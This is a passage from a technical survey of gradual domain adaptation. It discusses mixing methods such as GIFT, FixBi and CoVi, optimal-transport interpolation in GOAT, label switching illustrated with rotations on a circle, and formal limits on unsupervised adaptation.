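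Halving the training to 500 steps widened most of the gaps. On images shifted by 50 to 100%, iterative self-training, with only two updates, fell to 47.7%, while GIFT reached 83.2%, 10 points more than it scored after 1,000 steps. GIFT's accuracy on scaled images also rose, from 61.5% to 67.7%. Why less training would help so much is unclear. GIFT's advantage is consistent in direction, but its exact size is uncertain because the scores are reported without uncertainties and the two sets of runs may have used different evaluation images.

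Some evidence also suggests that the mixtures act like real intermediate data. Abnar and colleagues tracked accuracy on images with known amounts of sideways shift while GIFT was training. As λ increased, accuracy improved first on slightly shifted images and later on strongly shifted ones, although GIFT was not given the amount of shift in any image.

### Results on natural shifts

GIFT's advantage nearly disappeared on shifts that nobody had designed. Abnar and colleagues used four collections:

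- Office31, with pictures of objects from Amazon as the source and from a webcam as the target
- FMoW, satellite images of buildings and land taken in different years
- Camelyon17, images of tissue from different hospitals, in which the model looks for tumours
- ImageNet-R, drawings and other artistic renditions of objects, for a model trained on the ImageNet photographs

They trained several source models, some with the help of other adaptation methods, and applied each form of self-training to the best one.

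| Method | Office31 | FMoW | Camelyon17 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best starting model | 75.0% | 52.5% | 93.4% | 38.5% |
| One round of self-training | 77.2% | 53.0% | 96.2% | 41.7% |
| Iterative self-training | 77.1% | 53.9% | 96.6% | 44.8% |
| GIFT | 76.1% | 53.9% | 97.3% | 46.2% |

GIFT trailed iterative self-training by 1 point on Office31, tied on FMoW and led by 0.7 and 1.4 points on the other two. Without uncertainties, none of these differences is convincing. A possible reason GIFT shows no clear advantage is that natural targets already contain both easy and hard examples, so iterative self-training can reach the harder ones on its own.

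Another possibility is that averaging imitates some kinds of shift better than others. In *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time*, Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2022) mixed source images with incoming test images while a model was in use. They paired images with similar predicted classes, kept the source label for the mixture and then self-trained on the test images. On ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise, snow and fog to photographs, the error fell from 65.2% with no mixing to 59.6% with equal shares of source and test image. On ImageNet-R, a 10% share of the test image lowered the error only from 55.4% to 55.2%, and equal shares raised it to 58.0%.

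Marsden and colleagues point out that mixing is a form of addition, so it suits corruptions that add something to the picture. Averaging a clear photograph with a foggy one gives an image that looks like thinner fog, but averaging a photograph with a pencil drawing doesn't give a more realistic drawing. This doesn't explain all of GIFT's results, since GIFT also did well on images shifted sideways, where nothing is added.

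### Mixing at fixed ratios

Most methods that mix domains build on mixup rather than moving λ from source to target. Mixup is a training technique that takes a weighted average of two examples and applies the same weights to their labels. For example, an image made of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. When mixup combines a source image with a target image, it uses the source image's true label and a pseudo-label for the target image.

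In *FixBi*, Na, Jung and colleagues (2020) trained two networks on such mixtures. The source-dominant network always trains at λ = 0.3 and the target-dominant network at λ = 0.7, where λ is again the target's share. The source-dominant network gets more reliable labels, while the target-dominant network gets images closer to those it will have to classify.

After a warm-up, each network's confident predictions on target images become training labels for the other. When a network is not confident, training lowers the probability of its top prediction, which is probably wrong. The two networks must also give similar predictions on an equal mixture of source and target, which keeps them from diverging. The final prediction combines the outputs of both.

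Na and colleagues compared three ways of setting the ratio, on the same shift from Amazon to webcam images. Accuracies for each network, before and after adding the mutual teaching, were:

| Ratio | Source-dominant, alone | Target-dominant, alone | Source-dominant, taught | Target-dominant, taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Random, each network in its own half | 86.0% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 81.0% |
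| Fixed at 0.3 and 0.7 | 86.3% | 86.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

Fixed mixing ratios beat random ones only when the two networks also trained each other. Another comparison confirms that the benefit came from having two networks with different strengths. Averaged over six shifts between the Office31 domains, accuracy was 87.0% when each network used a different ratio, and 84.2% or 84.7%, depending on the ratio, when both used the same one.

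The collapse to 29.6% shows the danger of moving too close to the target too early. That network trained on mixtures of 50% to 100% target features, so much of its training relied on wrong pseudo-labels. GIFT also reaches 100% target features, but only after its teacher has adapted to mixtures with each smaller share.

### Finding a ratio for each pair

A single mixing ratio does not suit every pair equally well. In the two-dimensional example, the mixture of the source A at (4, 0) and the target B at (2, 5) keeps the label A until the target's share passes 57%. In *Contrastive Vicinal Space for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Na, Han and colleagues (2021) found that, before adaptation, trained networks also often give the source's label to a mixture that is mostly target. They call this bias equilibrium collapse, and their method, CoVi, tries to correct it.

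The predicted label changes at the λ where the main network is most uncertain. CoVi therefore trains a second, small network to predict this λ from the features of a pair. The main network then trains on the mixture at that λ, with the usual mixed label. As the main network improves, the small network has to find new points where the main network is most uncertain.

CoVi uses the switching point in two further ways. Just to either side of it, the network's top two predictions should be the same two classes in opposite order, so CoVi trains the network on each mixture using the other mixture's top two predictions, swapped, as labels. Farther towards the target, CoVi blends one target image separately with small amounts of two different source images and trains the network to give both blends the same label. The source images serve only as a disturbance here, so the network learns to recognise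 the target image despite them.

On Office31, Na and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 86.5% for the starting method. Accuracy rose to 90.4% with the learned ratios, 91.1% after adding the swapped guesses and 91.8% after adding the blends. Most of the gain therefore came from the learned ratios, which train the network at the point of greatest confusion. After adaptation, the predicted label switched at a target share of about 50%, as it does when a network has true labels for both domains.

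### A fixed mixture against a moving one

FixBi keeps its mixtures at the same positions between source and target throughout training. CoVi's mixing ratios change with the network's uncertainty rather than progressing from source to target. Both methods use the mixtures to make one network less sensitive to the difference between domains. GIFT uses its mixtures as a sequence, and the model trained at one λ supplies the labels for the next. Moving the mixture toward the target lets the pseudo-labels improve before the method depends on them heavily, but it also lets an error at one λ pass to all the later ones.

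Mixing without a schedule remains common. *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* (2025) mixes source features with features steered towards the target, using a random ratio for each mixture. *AIDA-ReID* (2026), on recognising the same person across cameras, observes that most methods still use static interpolation, and proposes adjusting the mixture in response to feedback during training.

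Two experiments compare fixed and moving mixtures. Abnar and colleagues ran a version of GIFT that presented mixtures at every λ simultaneously. Updating the teacher more often helped this version much less than it helped ordinary GIFT, and accuracy fell beyond a certain number of updates. Both versions used the same mixtures, so the order of presentation accounts for the difference.

The other experiment, in *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, used only source and target data and mixed training losses instead of features. The loss on the source had weight 1 − ϱ and the loss on the target had weight ϱ. With four intermediate steps, accuracies were:

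| Weight on the target loss | Rotated MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Rising in equal steps | 88.1% | 85.3% |
| Random values in rising order | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Random values in any order | 86.1% | 84.1% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 84.1% | 84.7% |

Steadily raising the weight beat keeping it fixed by 4 points on the digits but by only 0.6 on the portraits. Random weights did about as well unsorted as sorted, so a rising order was not enough by itself, and the even spacing may have mattered too. Changing the weights only shifts emphasis from source to target examples, whereas GIFT moves the examples themselves. The result therefore supports a gradual schedule but cannot show whether averaged features are good intermediate data.

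## How does optimal transport choose the points in between?

GIFT pairs source and target examples one batch at a time. Optimal transport, a branch of mathematics, can match two whole data sets at once by finding how to turn one distribution into the other with the least total movement. The matching defines a route between them, because each source point can move gradually towards its partner. A bound on the error of gradual self-training suggests that this route is a good place for intermediate domains.

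### Why the length of the path matters

In the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, the final error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* replaced this with a bound in which the errors add up instead of multiplying:

target error ≤ source error + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT)).

Here T is the number of steps, n is the number of examples in each domain, and Δ is the average Wasserstein distance between consecutive domains. O omits constant factors, and Õ also omits logarithmic factors. The term T/√n comes from training on a finite sample at every step, while the last term shrinks as the total number of examples grows. The proof assumes that small changes in the input change the classifier's output only slightly, and makes a similar assumption about the loss.

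The term TΔ is the sum of the distances between successive domains, or the length of the path. It is the only term that depends on where the intermediate domains lie. Suppose all the source data sit at 0 and all the target data at 10. Stopping at 3 and 7 on the way gives a path of length 10, but stopping at 14 gives 14 + 4 = 18. For any series of domains μ₀, μ₁, …, μ_T, the triangle inequality gives

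W(μ₀, μ₁) + W(μ₁, μ₂) + … + W(μ_T₋₁, μ_T) ≥ W(μ₀, μ_T).

The two sides of the inequality are equal when the domains lie in order along a Wasserstein geodesic, the shortest path from source to target. He et al. therefore aim to generate intermediate domains on or near the geodesic. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) relies on the same inequality, and *Pave Your Own Path* (Zeng et al., 2026) extends the argument to graphs.

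He et al. also recommend spacing the domains evenly. This keeps the largest jump as small as possible, which matters because pseudo-labels deteriorate over large jumps. Even spacing does not change the total path length, since stops at 1, 2 and 9 on a line from 0 to 10 give the same total as stops at 2.5, 5 and 7.5.

The bound is also a poor guide to how many domains to use. Along the geodesic, TΔ stays the same regardless of the number of intermediate domains, while T/√n grows with every step. If we ignore the hidden constants and logarithms, the bound is lowest for a single direct jump, which usually works badly in practice. He and colleagues avoid this result by capping the average distance per step, so that a long path needs more steps. In the experiments in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, the target error fell and then rose as T increased on all four benchmarks. He and colleagues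 suggest choosing the number by trial, using target examples with confident pseudo-labels as a validation set.

### The transport problem

*Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) traces the subject to 1781, when Gaspard Monge asked how to fill a ditch from a pile of sand with the least effort. Monge's version sends all the sand at one place to a single destination, so some targets can't be reached. For example, a source that lies entirely at 0 can't be turned into a target with half its mass at −1 and half at 1. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich solved this problem by allowing the mass at a point to split.

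Kantorovich's version looks for a transport plan, a table γ whose entry γᵢⱼ is the amount of mass that moves from source point xᵢ to target point yⱼ. For m source points and n target points of equal weight, the problem is to

minimise Σ γᵢⱼ c(xᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all i and j,

subject to three conditions:

- Each source point sends out exactly 1/m in total.
- Each target point receives exactly 1/n in total.
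- No entry of the table is negative.

The cost c is usually the distance between the two points or its square. Because the total cost and the conditions are linear in γ, linear programming can solve the problem.

Two results in *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) keep the solutions manageable. When both domains have the same number of equally weighted points, at least one optimal plan is a one-to-one matching. When the numbers differ, some mass may have to split, but there is always an optimal plan with at most m + n − 1 non-zero entries, where m and n are the numbers of source and target points. For example, with two source points and three target points, each source point might send 1/3 of the total mass to a target of its own and 1/6 to the target they share. This plan has four non-zero entries, which is the limit for two source and three target points.

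### A plan worked by hand

Take three source points and three target points with two features each, and let the cost be the squared distance:

| | Target (2, 1) | Target (4, 1) | Target (0, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source (0, 0) | 5 | 17 | 36 |
| Source (2, 0) | 1 | 5 | 40 |
| Source (0, 4) | 13 | 25 | 4 |

The domains have the same number of points, so we only need to compare the six one-to-one matchings. Each matching's total cost is the sum of one entry from each row and column, and the six totals are 14, 22, 54, 62, 70 and 70. The diagonal matching has the lowest total, 5 + 5 + 4 = 14. Each point has a third of the mass, so the average cost is 14/3, and W₂ is its square root, about 2.16.

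The source point (2, 0) and the target (2, 1) are the closest pair, only 1 apart, but the optimal plan does not join them because that would match (0, 0) with the distant (4, 1) and raise the total to 22. Matching each source point to its nearest target would send both (0, 0) and (2, 0) to (2, 1) and leave (4, 1) without a partner.

The halfway domain consists of the midpoints of the matched pairs:

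| Source | Target | Halfway |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| (2, 0) | (4, 1) | (3, 0.5) |
| (0, 4) | (0, 6) | (0, 5) |

Each point has covered half its distance, so its squared distance from the source is a quarter of the original. The squared distances are now 1.25, 1.25 and 1. Their average is about 1.17, and the square root of that is 1.08, half the distance of 2.16 between source and target. The halfway domain is equally far from the target, so the path through it has length 1.08 + 1.08 = 2.16, the same as the direct path.

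The matching with a total cost of 22 gives a very different halfway domain. The points that start at (0, 0) and (2, 0) both reach (2, 0.5), then separate again. The path through this domain has length 2.71, about a quarter longer than the shortest path. If the two points belonged to different classes, a classifier would have to give both labels to the same feature vector.

### The geodesic

The same construction works at any fraction t of the way. Each pair with γᵢⱼ above zero contributes the point

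(1 − t) xᵢ + t yⱼ, with weight γᵢⱼ,

and the domains for t from 0 to 1 form the geodesic. They pass at a constant speed, which *CyclOT* (2026) writes for W₂ as

W₂(μₛ, μₜ) = |t − s| W₂(μ₀, μ₁).

Equal steps in t therefore give equally spaced domains. The interpolation formula is the same as in GIFT, with t in place of λ, but here optimal transport determines the pairs.

*Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling* (2017) proves that, for p greater than 1, these straight-line paths are the only constant-speed shortest paths under W_p. Under W₁, another shortest path mixes the two domains in changing proportions, which *Continuous-Flow Graph Transportation Distances* (2016) describes as a path that "teleports" mass from one to the other. In the example above, the halfway domain on this path would contain all six original points, each with weight 1/6, and no points between them.

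Kumar and colleagues tried almost exactly this path on rotated digits, and it worked barely better than adapting directly to the target. The path-length bound can't explain this result, because it also holds for p = 1, where both paths are equally long. The case for moving the points therefore depends on experiments and on choosing p above 1, as well as on the theorem.

### GOAT

*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* left the construction of domains near the geodesic to future work. He (2023), in *Generative gradual domain adaptation with optimal transport*, a master's thesis, presented an algorithm for it called GOAT, which He and colleagues later published with the theory. The steps are:

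1. Train a network on the source labels, continue with self-training on any given domains, and freeze the early layers as the encoder.
2. Turn every source and target example into a feature vector with the encoder.
3. Solve the transport problem between the two sets of vectors.
4. If the solver was approximate, set the small entries of the plan to zero.
5. For each step t from 1 to T and each remaining entry γᵢⱼ, generate the vector (1 − t/T) zᵢ + (t/T) zⱼ, where zᵢ and zⱼ are the features of the matched source and target examples.
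6. Starting from the source classifier, self-train on these domains in order. The last one, at t = T, is the target.

Self-training can also weight each generated vector by its γᵢⱼ, so that a pair carrying little mass has little influence.

GOAT computes the matching once, before adaptation begins, whereas GIFT pairs new batches throughout training. GOAT matches examples using only their features, while GIFT's transport cost also includes the teacher's predicted labels. At each step, the current classifier labels GOAT's generated vectors, as in ordinary gradual self-training. GOAT does not copy labels from the source examples used to generate them.

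When some real intermediate domains exist, GOAT treats each neighbouring pair of domains as a source and a target and generates new domains between them. Two given intermediate domains make three such pairs, so generating four domains for each pair adds twelve. The path passes through every given domain, which limits how far its straight segments can stray from the true shift.

For the image benchmarks, He and colleagues used a network of four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, followed by three fully connected layers. The first two convolutional layers formed the encoder and the rest formed the classifier. They trained the network for ten passes over each domain, leaving out the 10% of examples on which the classifier was least confident.

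### The cost of finding the plan

With n points in each domain, the exact solver takes time of order n³ log n, so doubling the data multiplies the time by a little more than eight. Storage is less of a problem because the plan has few non-zero entries. For two domains of 50,000 images each, the full table has 2.5 billion entries, but an exact solution needs at most 99,999 non-zero entries.

For larger data sets, He and colleagues suggest entropy-regularized transport, which adds a penalty to the total cost:

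minimise Σ γᵢⱼ c(xᵢ, yⱼ) + λ Σ γᵢⱼ log γᵢⱼ.

The penalty is lower when the mass is spread over many entries. Its strength, λ, is unrelated to the λ in GIFT. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this version in time roughly proportional to n², so doubling the data only about quadruples the time.

In exchange, the plan becomes blurred, splitting a source point's mass between targets. With only the first two source points and first two target points of the worked example, the exact plan sends all of each source point's mass to one partner. With λ = 1, about 98% goes to that partner and 2% to the other target, while with λ = 4 the shares are 73% and 27%. As λ approaches zero, the plan approaches an exact solution.

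Every stray entry also adds a point to each intermediate domain, and nearly all the entries of a blurred plan are above zero. With 50,000 images in each domain, such a plan could generate billions of vectors per step. GOAT therefore removes entries in one of two ways. The simpler way is to set every entry below a threshold to zero, which would remove the 2% share in the example but probably not the 27% share.

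The other way uses the source labels. For each target point, GOAT adds up the mass that arrives from each source class, which gives a rough prediction of the target's label. A target that receives 98% of its mass from one class has a clearer prediction than one whose mass is split 73% to 27%. GOAT can drop targets whose predictions fall below a chosen confidence.

He and colleagues state that well-chosen cutoffs reduce the storage to the order of m + n without noticeably harming performance. But their main experiments used the exact solver, so they did not test the cutoffs.

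### Why unlabelled features can be enough

The error bound measures distances between labelled distributions, but the transport plan uses only feature vectors. To connect the two, He and colleagues assume that the label depends on the features in the same way in every domain. Writing Z for the features and Y for the label, the assumption is

μᵢ(Y | Z) = μⱼ(Y | Z) for any two domains i and j.

Under the covariate shift assumption, which is widespread in work on domain adaptation, examples with the same feature vector have the same chance of belonging to each class, whichever domain they come from. The domains may still differ greatly in how common each feature vector is.

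Raw pixels can easily violate it. If the shift turned digits upside down, the same image could be a 6 in the source and a 9 in the target, and no method using only the images could tell which label was right. No encoder that receives only the image would be suitable for such a shift, because it would give the 6 and the 9 the same features.

Under this assumption, He and colleagues replace the distance between labelled distributions with the distance between unlabelled features. This replacement is strictly valid only if the optimal plan also joins points of the same class. Suppose a single feature determines the class, and in every domain points below 5 are in class A and points above 5 are in class B. A plan that moves a source point from 4 to 6 changes its class from A to B, even though the labelling rule has not changed. The distance between the features is then smaller than the distance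 between the labelled distributions, and the bound no longer follows from the feature distance alone. The section "When do two endpoints fail to determine the path?" covers this error, which is called label switching.

The assumption is also hard to check because it concerns the labels of the target and intermediate domains, which are unavailable. GOAT trains its encoder on source labels and pseudo-labels, but this training does not guarantee features with the required property.

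### Which layer to interpolate in

He and colleagues tested the choice of feature space on Rotated MNIST, with two given intermediate domains and four generated domains in each gap. They compared generating the points in the input space and in the output space of each of the four convolutional layers. Accuracy rose sharply from the input to the second layer, which did best, and fell in the deeper layers.

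Averaging the pixels of an upright 1 and the same 1 rotated by 45 degrees produces two faint crossed strokes instead of one stroke at 22.5 degrees. The straight line between the two images in pixel space leaves the set of rotated digits immediately, even if the transport plan has matched them correctly. The shortest path under the Wasserstein distance is therefore not necessarily realistic, because the distance depends on how the features represent the data.

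He et al. illustrated the benefit of learned features with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short vectors and decodes them back into images. They trained it without labels on source and target digits. Interpolating between the vectors and decoding the results produced digits at intermediate angles, while interpolating directly between the images produced results that did not resemble a rotation.

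It is less clear why the deeper layers do worse. Their features depend more on what the network learned from the source, so they may already place some target digits near the wrong class. GOAT also freezes the encoder, so a deeper encoder leaves fewer layers for self-training to adapt. The test changes both factors at once, so either could cause the drop. The best layer may also differ for another network or shift.

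### Which points to pair

A second test, also on Rotated MNIST with two given domains, asked whether the plan itself matters or whether any mixture of source and target features would do. He and colleagues compared four plans:

- The random plan picks pairs at random and gives them random weights.
- The uniform plan picks pairs at random and gives them equal weights.
- The optimal plan comes from the exact transport solver.
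- The oracle plan joins each digit to its own rotated copy.

The random and uniform plans contained as many pairs as the oracle plan and so generated as much data, but they gave almost no gain over gradual self-training on the given domains alone. The optimal plan did much better and came close to the oracle. On this benchmark, generated data help only if the plan pairs the right points, which agrees with the poor results of random pairing in GIFT.

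The random plans were a weak baseline, though. Drawing 50,000 pairs at random from all possible pairs of 50,000 source and 50,000 target images leaves more than a third of the source images without a partner and gives many others several. These plans break the conditions of the transport problem as well as joining the wrong digits. A random one-to-one matching would have used every image once and isolated the effect of the pairing.

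This version of the benchmark also favoured the optimal plan because it has a perfect matching for the solver to find. The two given domains split the 45-degree rotation into 15-degree gaps, so the solver only had to match digits that still looked much alike. When He and colleagues removed the given domains, GOAT did no better on these digits than plain self-training (discussed in "How do generated domains compare with real ones?").

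## When do two endpoints fail to determine the path?

A method that has only source and target data usually assumes that each source example belongs with the target examples it most resembles. After a large shift, a source class can be closer to another class's target examples than to its own. The generated path is then smooth but leads to the wrong labels, an error called label switching.

### Two classes on a circle

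Suppose class A is at 0 degrees on the unit circle, at (1, 0), and class B is at 180 degrees, at (−1, 0). The true shift rotates both points anticlockwise by 120 degrees, so in the target A is at 120 degrees and B is at 300 degrees. The adaptation method is given the two target points but not their labels.

Two points on the circle separated by an angle θ have a squared distance of 2 − 2 cos θ:

| | Target at 120° (really A) | Target at 300° (really B) |
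|---|---|---|
| Source A at 0° | 3 | 1 |
| Source B at 180° | 1 | 3 |

Matching each class to its own final position has a transport cost of 3 per point, while matching it to the other class's position has a cost of 1, so optimal transport swaps the classes. The resulting path turns clockwise and never passes near the real intermediate positions.

The source classifier makes the same mistake. The boundary with the widest margin is the vertical line through the centre, with A on the right. Target A, at (−0.5, 0.87), falls on the left and gets the pseudo-label B, while target B gets the pseudo-label A. Self-training directly on the target fits both wrong labels perfectly. Gradual self-training on domains generated from the swapped plan ends with the same labels, even with more steps, because each step is small and consistent with the previous one.

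In this picture, the true match moves the points a shorter distance than the false one for rotations up to 90 degrees. With K classes spaced evenly around the circle, the limit is 180/K degrees, or only 18 degrees for ten classes.

Real classes are spread out, so errors can appear gradually as the rotation angle grows. *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation* (2015) tested this on two interlocking crescents, one for each class, with the target rotated by 10 to 90 degrees. When the source labels also helped choose the plan, results were nearly optimal below 40 degrees. In a similar test in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport* (2026), ordinary optimal transport made no errors at 10 degrees, but larger angles were generally harder.

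Another remedy, used in *Joint Distribution Optimal Transportation for Domain Adaptation* (2017), is to add a penalty to the transport cost of a pair when the source label disagrees with the classifier's prediction for the target example. On three classes rotated by 45 degrees, balancing distance and label cost worked better than relying mainly on either. But on the circle, the penalty would favour the swapped match even more, because the classifier has switched the labels too.

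### Two rotations, one target

Any algorithm given only the two endpoints can fail on the circle, because two rotations produce the same unlabelled target with opposite labels. A rotation by +120 degrees takes A to 120 degrees and B to 300, while a rotation by −60 degrees takes A to 300 degrees and B to 120.

A method that sees only the labelled source and the unlabelled target receives the same input for both rotations, so it must give the same labels. The correct labels for one rotation are all wrong for the other, so the method's accuracies in the two cases add up to 100% whatever labels it chooses. Collecting more examples from the same two domains does not change this.

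Knowing that the shift is a rotation is not enough to determine the path either. Britos and Bourel (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Domain Adaptation for Rotated Linear Regression*, report that optimal transport in the plane recovers the underlying rotation when the cost is based on a p-norm with p ≥ 2. This cannot hold for every rotation of every data set, because Euclidean distance is the p = 2 case and the transport plan on the circle implies a rotation of −60 degrees instead of +120.

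Real classes are rarely this symmetrical, and a difference between them can reveal which rotation took place. If A makes up 70% of the source and the class proportions do not change, the larger target group must be A. But optimal transport does not use this information. It sends all of B's mass to the target's A group and an equal amount of A's mass to the target's B group, so 60% of the mass still ends up in the wrong class.

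Some assumption beyond the data is therefore unavoidable. Three are common:

- Small displacement: optimal transport assumes that the data moved as little as possible. On the circle, this selects the rotation by −60 degrees.
- Shared labelling in feature space: this is GOAT's covariate shift assumption. Both rotations satisfy it, because A and B never pass through the same position on either route, so the assumption cannot choose between them.
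- Confident predictions: self-training trusts pseudo-labels far from the decision boundary. The two target points are equally far from the source boundary, and a new boundary can separate them equally well under either labelling, so confidence gives no warning.

The bound that He and colleagues calculate from feature distances would also understate the shift on the circle, where the feature distance is 1 but moving each class to its true position requires a distance of √3, about 1.7. GGF, a flow-based method covered in "Can a learned flow carry samples across with their labels?", adds a term intended to preserve labels.

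### Formal limits on adaptation

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions:

1. The unlabelled source and target distributions are similar.
2. Some classifier in the chosen family has low error on both domains.
3. The same input has the same label probabilities in both domains (covariate shift).

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives two theorems showing that no method without target labels is guaranteed to succeed under the third assumption and only one of the others. For any such method and any sample sizes, some labelling satisfies the two remaining assumptions but still leads to a target error of at least 1/2, with probability at least 1/2. The theorem that drops the first assumption requires a family containing nested classifiers, such as thresholds on a line, while the one that drops the second requires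 a family that is simple compared with the set of possible inputs.

The circle satisfies the second and third assumptions but not the first. Similarity depends on whether two classifiers in the family can agree on the source but disagree on the target. A straight boundary through 150 and 330 degrees labels both domains correctly if the rotation was +120 degrees. Another, through 60 and 240 degrees, labels both correctly if the rotation was −60 degrees. The two boundaries agree on every source point and disagree on every target point, so the domains are as dissimilar as this measure allows.

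Without the second assumption, adaptation can fail even when the domains almost coincide. The survey describes points spaced evenly along a line, with source points of class 0 alternating with target points of class 1. The spacing can be arbitrarily small. Each domain on its own has a perfect threshold classifier, but the best source classifier mislabels nearly the whole target. Kumar and colleagues' theory rules out this case by requiring the class proportions to stay fixed.

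These theorems concern the worst case. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, instead average over the problems a method might face. Their measure, U, is the uncertainty that remains about the target labels after the method has seen all its data, averaged over the target. With two classes, any method's expected error satisfies

error ≥ U²/4 + e²,

where e is the lowest expected error that any method could achieve. If the two rotations of the circle are equally likely, U is 1 bit and e is 1/2, so the bound is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The same bound holds with infinite samples.

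*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that a small source error cannot always guarantee a small target error when the domains are far apart. Yet distance alone is a poor measure of difficulty. Dong and colleagues give an example in which the source covers a quarter of a circle and a straight boundary separates the classes. The boundary is known to pass through the centre, but its angle is unknown. If the target is the opposite quarter, the best method makes no errors, because any boundary through the centre gives opposite points opposite labels. If the target is a neighbouring quarter, the best possible error averages 12.5%, even though the Wasserstein distance from the source is smaller.

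A shortage of data can also make adaptation impossible in practice, even when enough data would settle the labels. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the required number of examples can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. In one of their settings, the target belongs entirely to one class, and a single labelled target example would reveal which. Without that label, the survey gives the minimum number of source and target examples combined as

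√((λ + 1)^d (1 − 2(ε + δ))).

Here d is the number of features, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Examples with different labels are at least 1/λ apart. For 40 features, with λ = 3 and both ε and δ at 0.1, the minimum is about 850 billion examples. Real data usually occupy a small part of the feature space, so we can infer little about an ordinary image collection from this worst case. But it does mean that a smooth labelling rule and similar domains are not always enough.

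### A real domain at 60 degrees

Suppose that unlabelled data are also available from halfway through the true rotation, with A at 60 degrees and B at 240. Each hop is now a turn of 60 degrees:

| Hop | True match, per point | Swapped match, per point |
|---|---|---|
| Source to 60° domain | 1 | 3 |
| 60° domain to target | 1 | 3 |

Optimal transport now matches both hops correctly, and domains generated within each hop lead towards the right class.

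Pseudo-labels also work if the classifier moves with the data. The source boundary labels both halfway points correctly. Retraining for the widest margin then turns the boundary 60 degrees, so it labels the target correctly. Without regularization, the boundary could stay where it was and mislabel the whole target.

The new domain does not fully remove the ambiguity. A rotation by −120 degrees would have produced the same unlabelled halfway points. The real domain helps because it makes the assumption of small displacement true for each hop, although it was false for the whole shift. A domain generated from the two endpoints cannot do this, because the same false assumption determines its position.

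Kumar and colleagues guarantee success when points move less than the classifier's margin at each step. On the circle, the margin and the movement in a 60-degree step are both exactly 1, so this example just misses the condition, although it still works. Two real domains, at 40 and 80 degrees, would reduce the movement per step to 0.68 and satisfy the condition.

Saberi, Najafi and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a stricter limit to stop errors from accumulating. Their two classes are round Gaussian clouds with standard deviation σ, centred at opposite points at least L from the origin. If each Wasserstein step is at most L/3, the final error is at most exp(−L²/18σ²), regardless of the number of steps. They explain that the limit prevents the clouds from swapping places, which would make them impossible to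 track. For clouds centred on the circle, seven equal steps, with six intermediate domains, would be enough to cover 120 degrees.

The guarantee also depends on knowing the shape of the classes. The method trains each classifier to perform well on the worst nearby distribution, but it considers only distributions made of two classes with that shape. Without that restriction, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

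Optimal transport can succeed where direct self-training fails. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, one class starts at (1, 1), passes through (1, 1/3) and ends at (1, −1/3), while the other class stays opposite it through the origin. A source classifier that uses only the second coordinate mislabels the whole target, and direct self-training cannot correct it. Optimal transport matches the classes correctly because the true match has a transport cost of about 1.8 per point, compared with about 4.4 for the swapped match. Its halfway domain is the same as the real one, and self-training on that domain can learn a classifier that labels the target correctly.

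### Straight lines and curved shifts

The generated and real domains coincide in that example because the classes move in straight lines. Under a rotation, points move along curves, so straight-line interpolation leaves the true path even when the matching is correct.

The midpoint between a point on the circle and its copy rotated by θ lies at the correct angle, θ/2, but its distance from the centre is only cos(θ/2). If we knew the true match for the 120-degree rotation, the halfway domain would have A at 60 degrees and B at 240, both at radius 1/2. The classes would be 1 apart instead of 2, halving the margin. For a rotation of 180 degrees, both classes would meet at the centre, and no classifier could separate them.

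With images, how much is lost depends on the pattern. Averaging an image with a copy rotated by θ reduces a pattern that repeats k times around the centre to |cos(kθ/2)| of its original strength. This factor is zero for the fourfold pattern of a plus sign (k = 4) and a rotation of 45 degrees.

He and colleagues suggest that this curvature is one reason GOAT did not improve on plain self-training for digits rotated by 45 degrees when it had no given intermediate domains ("How do generated domains compare with real ones?" gives the figures). On the circle, the midpoint of a straight line between two points 45 degrees apart has radius 0.92. Two real intermediate domains would divide that turn into 15-degree steps, and the midpoint of each step would have radius 0.99.

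GOAT already interpolates in a learned feature space, so this explanation holds only if the encoder did not map the rotation to a straight line. An encoder that represented each point on the circle by its angle would make interpolation follow the circle exactly, but this would solve only half the problem, because source A would still be closer to the target at 300 degrees than to the one at 120.

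Label switching might also have contributed to GOAT's failure, since a digit rotated by 45 degrees may resemble a different digit more than its own upright copy. He and colleagues compared the optimal plan with the oracle plan using two given domains, where wrong matches and the straight path are both milder problems. Repeating the comparison without given domains would help separate the two causes. If the oracle plan raised accuracy substantially, wrong matches would be a major cause, while if accuracy stayed low, the straight path would be the more likely cause.

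## Can a learned flow carry samples across with their labels?

GOAT moves every sample in a straight line towards a partner chosen in advance. A flow has no fixed partners. It uses a velocity field, a rule that gives a direction and a speed for every point in feature space at every moment. A sample at x then moves according to

dx/dt = v(x, t),

and a computer follows it in small steps, each time adding v(x, t) multiplied by the length of the step. If the source samples move like this until they resemble the target data, a snapshot of them at any moment along the way is an intermediate domain.

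The paths can be curved. For example, a field that gives the point (a, b) the velocity (−b, a) rotates every point anticlockwise around the origin. In the earlier circle example, this field carries class A along the circle itself from 0 to 120 degrees.

Each sample the flow moves starts as a labelled source example, so it can keep its label. Under a smooth field, two samples that start in different places are never in the same place at the same time, so no point gets two labels. The labels can still be wrong on arrival, because a smooth flow can follow a route that causes label switching. The four methods in this section differ most in how they try to prevent this.

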